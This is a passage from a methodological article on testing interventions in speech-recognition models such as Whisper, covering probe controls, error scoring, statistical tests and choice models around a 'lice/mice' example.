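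Patching one component also doesn't show whether its effect depends on another. Kadu and colleagues tested for this dependence between two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small by measuring the later head's effect with the earlier head unchanged and then altered. The effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

The same design would help with "white lice", where an encoder patch may matter only because the decoder has already written "white". The researcher would run the model with and without the patch, each time with either "white" or a neutral word in the decoder's text so far, for four runs in total. If the patch raises the score of "lice" by 2 points in both contexts, it probably changed the evidence from the audio. If it raises the score by 2 points after "white" but not after the neutral word, its effect depends on the expectation that "white" creates.

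### Can the probe learn anything?

Researchers often choose a location or direction with a probe, so a misleading probe can spoil the intervention that follows. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They trained probes to recognise 45 parts of speech from the activations of a text model called ELMo, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probes again. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising which word has which label:

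| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe scores slightly higher on real labels, but it does almost as well on meaningless ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the activations organise words by part of speech. The method is still in use. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), for example, applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

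The random-label check works only if the same words appear in training and testing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that memorised labels don't help when every test item is new. A probe trained on "Poland" and tested on "Finland" would do badly on random labels even if it relied entirely on the ending "-land", and its selectivity would look high.

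*Excess Separability* (2026) therefore requires a second control for probes that compare two sets of items, the best classifier a researcher can build from superficial differences between the sets. For spoken words, this is the phoneme-only baseline that would test whether Whisper's encoder separates countries from clothing by sound. A probe for meaning has to beat both this baseline and the random-label control.

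### Predictions

The table below applies these tests to an intervention that makes "mice" more likely when the speaker says "lice". It assumes that the words are well matched and that the researcher compares scores rather than transcripts, since a transcript can stay the same while the scores change. If an intervention does several things at once, its results will combine more than one column.

| Test | Sound encoding | Competition among word forms | Contextual expectation | Meaning | Non-specific damage |
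|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mice" against "dice", neutral lead-in | Equal gains if equally confusable | Equal gains if equally common | Equal gains | "Mice" gains more | No consistent difference |
| "Fleas" against "flaws", neutral lead-in | No difference | No difference | No difference | "Fleas" gains more | No consistent difference |
| "La" to "ma" | Same shift as in words | Little or no shift | Little or no shift | Little or no shift | Same as other disturbances |
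| Sentence that favours "mice" instead of a neutral one | Similar gain for "mice" | Similar gain | Larger gain | Similar gain, unless the model uses meaning to predict words | No consistent difference |
| French "poux" translated into English, neutral sentence | "Mice" does not gain | "Mice" does not gain | "Mice" does not gain | "Mice" gains | No consistent gain |
| Random changes of equal size | Different pattern | Different pattern | Different pattern | Different pattern | Same pattern |

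## How should shifts towards sound-alike words be scored and tested?

These predictions are about the scores that a model gives to words, but the easiest result to report is the share of new words that sound like the old ones. A high share proves little, because recognisers make mostly sound-alike errors even without an intervention. Errors also commonly change what a sentence means. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* found that 88.5% of substitutions changed the meaning, and that 26.5% changed it while sounding similar to the original word and making sense in the sentence.

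A share can also rise while the errors it describes become rarer. Magoshi, Sakai and Kawahara (2026), in *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition*, measured the homophone share of substitutions, which is the proportion of wrong characters or words with the same pronunciation as the right ones. They trained one speech LLM on ten hours of Mandarin speech, and another whose language model had first learned to convert phonemes into text:

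| | Standard training | Phoneme training first |
|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | 39.1% | 11.1% |
| Homophone share of substitutions | 13.2% | 37.8% |
| Homophone errors per 100 characters (estimate) | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Other errors per 100 characters (estimate) | 33.9 | 6.9 |

The estimates assume that nearly all errors were substitutions with known pronunciations. The homophone share almost tripled because most of the other errors disappeared. An intervention that adds unrelated errors would lower the share of sound-alike words without preventing any of them. Researchers should therefore report the number of errors of each type per 100 words tested, as well as the shares.

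### Why score every candidate word?

The top word changes only when another word overtakes it. If "rice" leads "lice" by 3 points of log probability, an intervention that shifts the difference by 2.9 points towards "lice" leaves the transcript unchanged, while a shift of 3.1 points changes the word. The difference between the two words' log probabilities shows that these effects are almost equal. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda say they trust this measure most when several disagree.

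Probabilities are harder to compare, because the same 2-point gain in score can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. The choice of measure can change which part of a model looks important. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the relative effect at the last token of a sentence's subject was 1.74 when they measured probabilities and 0.77 when they measured score differences.

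Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that score differences can make damage that evens out all the scores look like a specific effect. Suppose the scores are 0 for "rice", −2 for "lice" and −20 for "table", and damage halves them to 0, −1 and −10. "Lice" has gained a point on "rice", as it would if the model's expectation of "rice" had weakened. But "table" has gained ten points, which a weaker expectation of "rice" wouldn't explain, so recording the scores of unrelated words helps reveal the damage. Evening out the scores can't put "lice" ahead of "rice", so it doesn't explain the transcripts that Glazer and colleagues restored, but it could mislead a study that reported only score differences.

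The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the whole output has changed. If $p(w)$ is the probability of a word before the intervention and $\tilde p(w)$ its probability afterwards, then:

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{\tilde p(w)}$$

*D* is zero if no probability changes. Two directions of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts, so matching them on *D* helps make the comparison fair. The researcher can scale each random direction until, on a separate set of recordings, it produces the same *D* as the tested intervention.

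### Phoneme errors, homophones and word vectors

Word error rate treats all wrong words alike. Phoneme error rate counts wrong sounds, so transcribing "lice" as "mice" or "dice" scores 33%, while transcribing it as "fleas" or "flaws" scores 100%. In *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition*, Poncelet and Van hamme (2026) trained a speech LLM to write phonemes before words and measured both rates. To calculate the phoneme error rate, they converted the correct transcript and the model's transcript into phonemes and compared the two. On clear recordings, the word error rate fell by 29%, from 5.9% to 4.2%, and the phoneme error rate fell by almost half. On harder recordings, the word error rate rose slightly while the phoneme error rate fell.

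The two rates can therefore move in opposite directions. For the word "bouquet", a model with standard training wrote "beaujolais" and a phoneme-trained model wrote "bockay". Each counts as one word error, but "bockay" sounds much closer to "bouquet". Word error rate can also exaggerate a single mishearing. When a recogniser wrote "some of us" for "summer's", the usual method would have counted three errors, but *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* counted one. None of these measures separates "mice" from "dice", so a lower phoneme error rate is compatible with all five explanations.

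The homophone share looks more informative, because a homophone error suggests that the model identified the sounds and chose the wrong spelling. But it depends heavily on the language. In the systems that Magoshi and colleagues tested, it was 13% to 54% in Mandarin, 5% to 11% in Japanese, and below 1% in Tatar. They ignored tone when counting Mandarin homophones, so some of those errors may have been misheard tones.

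The fastText vectors that Glazer and colleagues used to measure meaning partly reflect spelling. FastText marks the beginning and end of a word, then adds up the vectors for the whole word and for every string of three to six characters in it (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016, *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*). "Lice" has ten such strings, including the word itself, and shares three with "rice": "ice", and "ice" and "ce" with the end mark. If the strings' vectors were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, spelling alone would give the two words a cosine similarity of 0.3. The nonword "runch" also gets a vector and shares ten of its 14 strings with "crunch".

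Vectors without these strings avoid this problem. On a standard English test, they correlated with human similarity ratings about as well as fastText did (0.72 compared with 0.71), although the strings helped with rare words.

Vectors from a large language model may still reflect sound. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a linear probe to predict a word's phonemes from its vector in Llama 3.2, a text model (*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*). The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when the vectors were random. Evidence on spelling is less clear, since *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier couldn't extract characters from token vectors.

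A researcher can check a similarity measure by applying it to words that are unrelated in meaning but alike in sound or spelling. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) uses rhymes whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite". If the measure rates such pairs as closer than random pairs, it is responding to sound. If it gives the same result for pairs like "cough" and "tough", which look more alike than they sound, it is responding at least partly to spelling. WordNet and human ratings are safer than any measure that fails this check.

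Meaning-related errors also need to be compared with those the same model makes without the intervention. *Speech Meets ELF* (2026) describes a diffusion-based recogniser that sometimes replaces a word with a synonym that sounds quite different, although most of its errors involve form. Synonym errors after an intervention would therefore be less surprising in that model than in Whisper.

### A worked example with 100 changed words

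The following counts are invented. A researcher collects 100 words that changed under the tested intervention and 100 that changed under random directions of matched size, then sorts them into the classes that aphasia researchers use:

| New word | Tested intervention | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Form-related | 62 | 60 |
| Meaning-related | 9 | 3 |
| Mixed | 5 | 2 |
| Unrelated | 24 | 35 |

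Mixed words count towards both totals, which gives 67 sound-alike words against 62, and 14 words related in meaning against 5. To test each difference, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two shares, $p$ the share in both samples combined, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of words:

$$z = \frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

For sound-alike words, *z* is 0.74. If both interventions produced the same mixture of errors, a difference at least this large would occur 46% of the time. Reporting only that "67% of the changes were sound-alikes" would hide that random directions produced almost the same share.

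The intervention may still have affected sound, because the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8-point decrease in the share to an 18-point increase. The researcher would need about 1,400 independent words per condition to detect a true difference of 67% against 62% with 80% power.

For words related in meaning, *z* is 2.17, and a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives 5%. Most of the excess comes from words that don't sound like the target (9 against 3). Among the sound-alike words, 5 of 67 are related in meaning, compared with 2 of 62, and *z* is 1.1. So even if the overall effect is real, the data don't show that meaning influenced which sound-alike word appeared.

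Comparing only the words that each intervention changed can also mislead. If the tested intervention changed 100 of 500 words and the random directions changed 100 of 2,000, the random sample contains only the words that change most easily. Comparing scores for the same full set of words under both interventions avoids this problem.

### Repeated words and many layers

The formula for *z* treats the 100 changes as independent. Suppose they came from 25 target words, each recorded by four speakers. If "lice" becomes "mice" for one speaker, it will probably do so for the others, so four such changes are weaker evidence than changes to four different words. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that allows for this. With many results, it comes to approximately:

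$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i d_{ci}\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_{ci}$ is the difference between the result for recording *i* of target word *c* and the average result, and *n* is the number of results. The formula adds up the differences for each word before squaring them, so the standard error grows when recordings of the same word give similar results. With four recordings per word and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.38 and *z* falls from 2.17 to 1.57. With perfect correlation, *z* falls to 1.09.

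Resampling serves the same purpose without a formula. The researcher draws 25 target words at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the result using all the recordings of each drawn word, and repeats this thousands of times. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups in this way, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does so for paraphrases of the same question. That paper also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of this example, *z* would be between 0.9 and 1.3.

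Testing many layers weakens the result further. If the researcher tried all 32 layers of Whisper's encoder and reported the best one, a result that occurs by chance 3% of the time in one layer would occur in at least one of them 62% of the time if the layers were independent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual 5% threshold by 32, which requires a *z* of about 3.2. Holm's method is slightly less strict, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the proportion of false findings among those reported. *evalci* applies these corrections to every comparison, including those a researcher might not have reported.

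Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so these corrections can be too strict. An alternative is to repeat the whole search with random directions. For each of *B* random sets, the researcher tests every layer and keeps the largest effect. If *k* of these equal or exceed the largest effect of the tested intervention, the p-value is:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. With 199, it is 0.5%.

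*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) finds layers in a text model with random weights whose activations seem to correlate with whether a film review is positive. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. A speech researcher can run a similar check by labelling one group of random directions "tested" and comparing it with a second random group. The full analysis should find an effect only about 5% of the time.

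### A model of the choice between words

Sorting errors into classes discards information, because "mice" and "dice" may differ in frequency and confusability as well as meaning. A choice model can estimate these influences together. For a given recording, it assigns each candidate word *w* a score $u_w$:

$$u_w = (\beta_A+\delta_A I)\log A_w + (\beta_F+\delta_F I)\log F_w + (\beta_C+\delta_C I)\log C_w + (\beta_M+\delta_M I)\,M_w$$

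$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

$A_w$ is the probability of confusing the spoken word with *w*, ideally taken from the model's own confusion matrix. $F_w$ is the frequency of *w*, $C_w$ is its probability in the sentence according to a text-only model, and $M_w$ is its similarity in meaning to the spoken word. *I* is 1 during the intervention and 0 otherwise, so each β is a weight without the intervention, and each δ is the change in that weight that the intervention causes.

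A researcher can't tell from a single pair of words which weight changed. In an invented example, "mice" is four times as confusable with "lice" as "dice" is, and twice as common. Its similarity in meaning to "lice" is 0.6, against 0.1 for "dice", and the sentence favours neither word. If "mice" gains 0.7 points over "dice", the gain could come from an increase of 0.5 in the weight of confusability (0.5 × log 4 ≈ 0.7), 1 in the weight of frequency (1 × log 2 ≈ 0.7) or 1.4 in the weight of meaning (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). To distinguish these explanations, the researcher needs many words for which the three properties vary separately.

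The correct word, such as "lice", matches its own meaning perfectly, so any intervention that makes the speech model less accurate could seem to reduce the weight of meaning. To avoid this, the researcher can leave out the correct word and model only the relative scores of the other words, or give the correct word a separate term.

### What would a change in each weight mean?

| Change during the intervention | Likely explanation | What else could cause it |
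|---|---|---|
| Weight of confusability falls | Weaker sound encoding | A confusion matrix from an unsuitable kind of noise |
| Weight of frequency rises | Stronger advantage for common word forms | Expectations that the text-only model doesn't capture |
| Weight of context falls | Weaker contextual expectation | Damage to how the model recognises the surrounding words |
| Weight of meaning rises | Altered meaning | Similar sound, spelling or contexts that the other terms miss |
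| All weights shrink in proportion | Non-specific damage | Lower confidence in general |

If white noise in Whisper's encoder weakens the expectation of "rice" after "white", the weight of context should fall while the other three weights stay about the same. A rise in the weight of context would suggest a stronger expectation. If all four weights halve, the patch has only made Whisper less decisive. Estimating these weights for the "white lice" experiment would require word scores from all 700 sentences.

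An intervention can also alter sounds without changing any weight. If the intended word is "lice", steering /l/ towards /r/ makes "rice" a more likely error and "mice" a less likely one, so the confusion probabilities themselves change. The single weight for confusability may not capture this change, but a separate term for each pair of consonants, or for a feature such as voicing, would.

The predictors are often correlated. In a neutral sentence, a word's contextual probability is close to its overall frequency, so their effects are hard to separate. Using $\log(C_w/F_w)$ as the context term helps, because it measures how much the sentence raises a word's probability above its usual level. If two predictors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times as large as it would be without the correlation. The weights can then change in opposite directions when the researcher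 adds or removes a few words. If the data can't separate context from meaning, the researcher should report a joint effect of the two.

If the confusion matrix is inaccurate, the meaning term can absorb some of the effect of sound, because similar-sounding words are slightly more likely to be related in meaning. One check is to add ordinary noise to recordings of words in neutral sentences. This shouldn't change the weight of meaning, so if it appears to, the meaning measure is probably picking up sound.

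The weights may also differ between target words. A mixed-effects model allows for this by estimating an average effect and how much it varies. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects such models to clustered standard errors and suggests comparing the two methods when some groups contain more redundant items than others.

### Choosing, testing and reporting an intervention

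The researcher should choose the intervention's layer and strength using one set of words and measure its effect on another. New recordings of the same words aren't enough, because an intervention tuned on "lice" and "mice" may work only for that pair. Both words should stay in the same set, because reversing a pair doesn't make it a new pair. The held-out words can also test the choice model. If letting the weight of meaning change doesn't improve the model's predictions for these words, there is little reason to claim an effect of meaning.

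Testing several strengths reveals more than testing one. McLaughlin and colleagues added a direction from one vowel to another to Llama's vector for "leet", and as they increased its strength, the model's suggested rhymes tended to switch to the new vowel. A gradual change like this is more convincing than a single strength that happens to work. If $E(\alpha)$ is the change in the score difference between "mice" and "dice" at strength α, the researcher can also reverse the direction and split the effect in two:

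$$\text{directional part} = \frac{E(\alpha)-E(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{symmetric part} = \frac{E(\alpha)+E(-\alpha)}{2}$$

If the difference rises by 1.4 points when the researcher pushes one way and falls by 0.6 when they push the other way, the directional part is 1.0 and the symmetric part is 0.4. General damage contributes mainly to the symmetric part, because it occurs whichever way the researcher pushes. Random directions can also have a directional part, so the tested direction should have a larger one than they do. For patching, the closest equivalent to reversing the direction is swapping the two recordings.

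Finally, the results should include words that the model transcribed correctly before the intervention. In the earlier invented example, random damage corrected 47 of Whisper's 153 errors but introduced 98 new ones. McNemar's test compares these two counts:

$$z = \frac{47-98}{\sqrt{47+98}} = -4.2$$

The damage clearly made transcription worse. A full report would give the number of errors corrected, errors introduced, wrong words replaced by other wrong words, and words left unchanged. It would also list every layer and strength the researcher tried.
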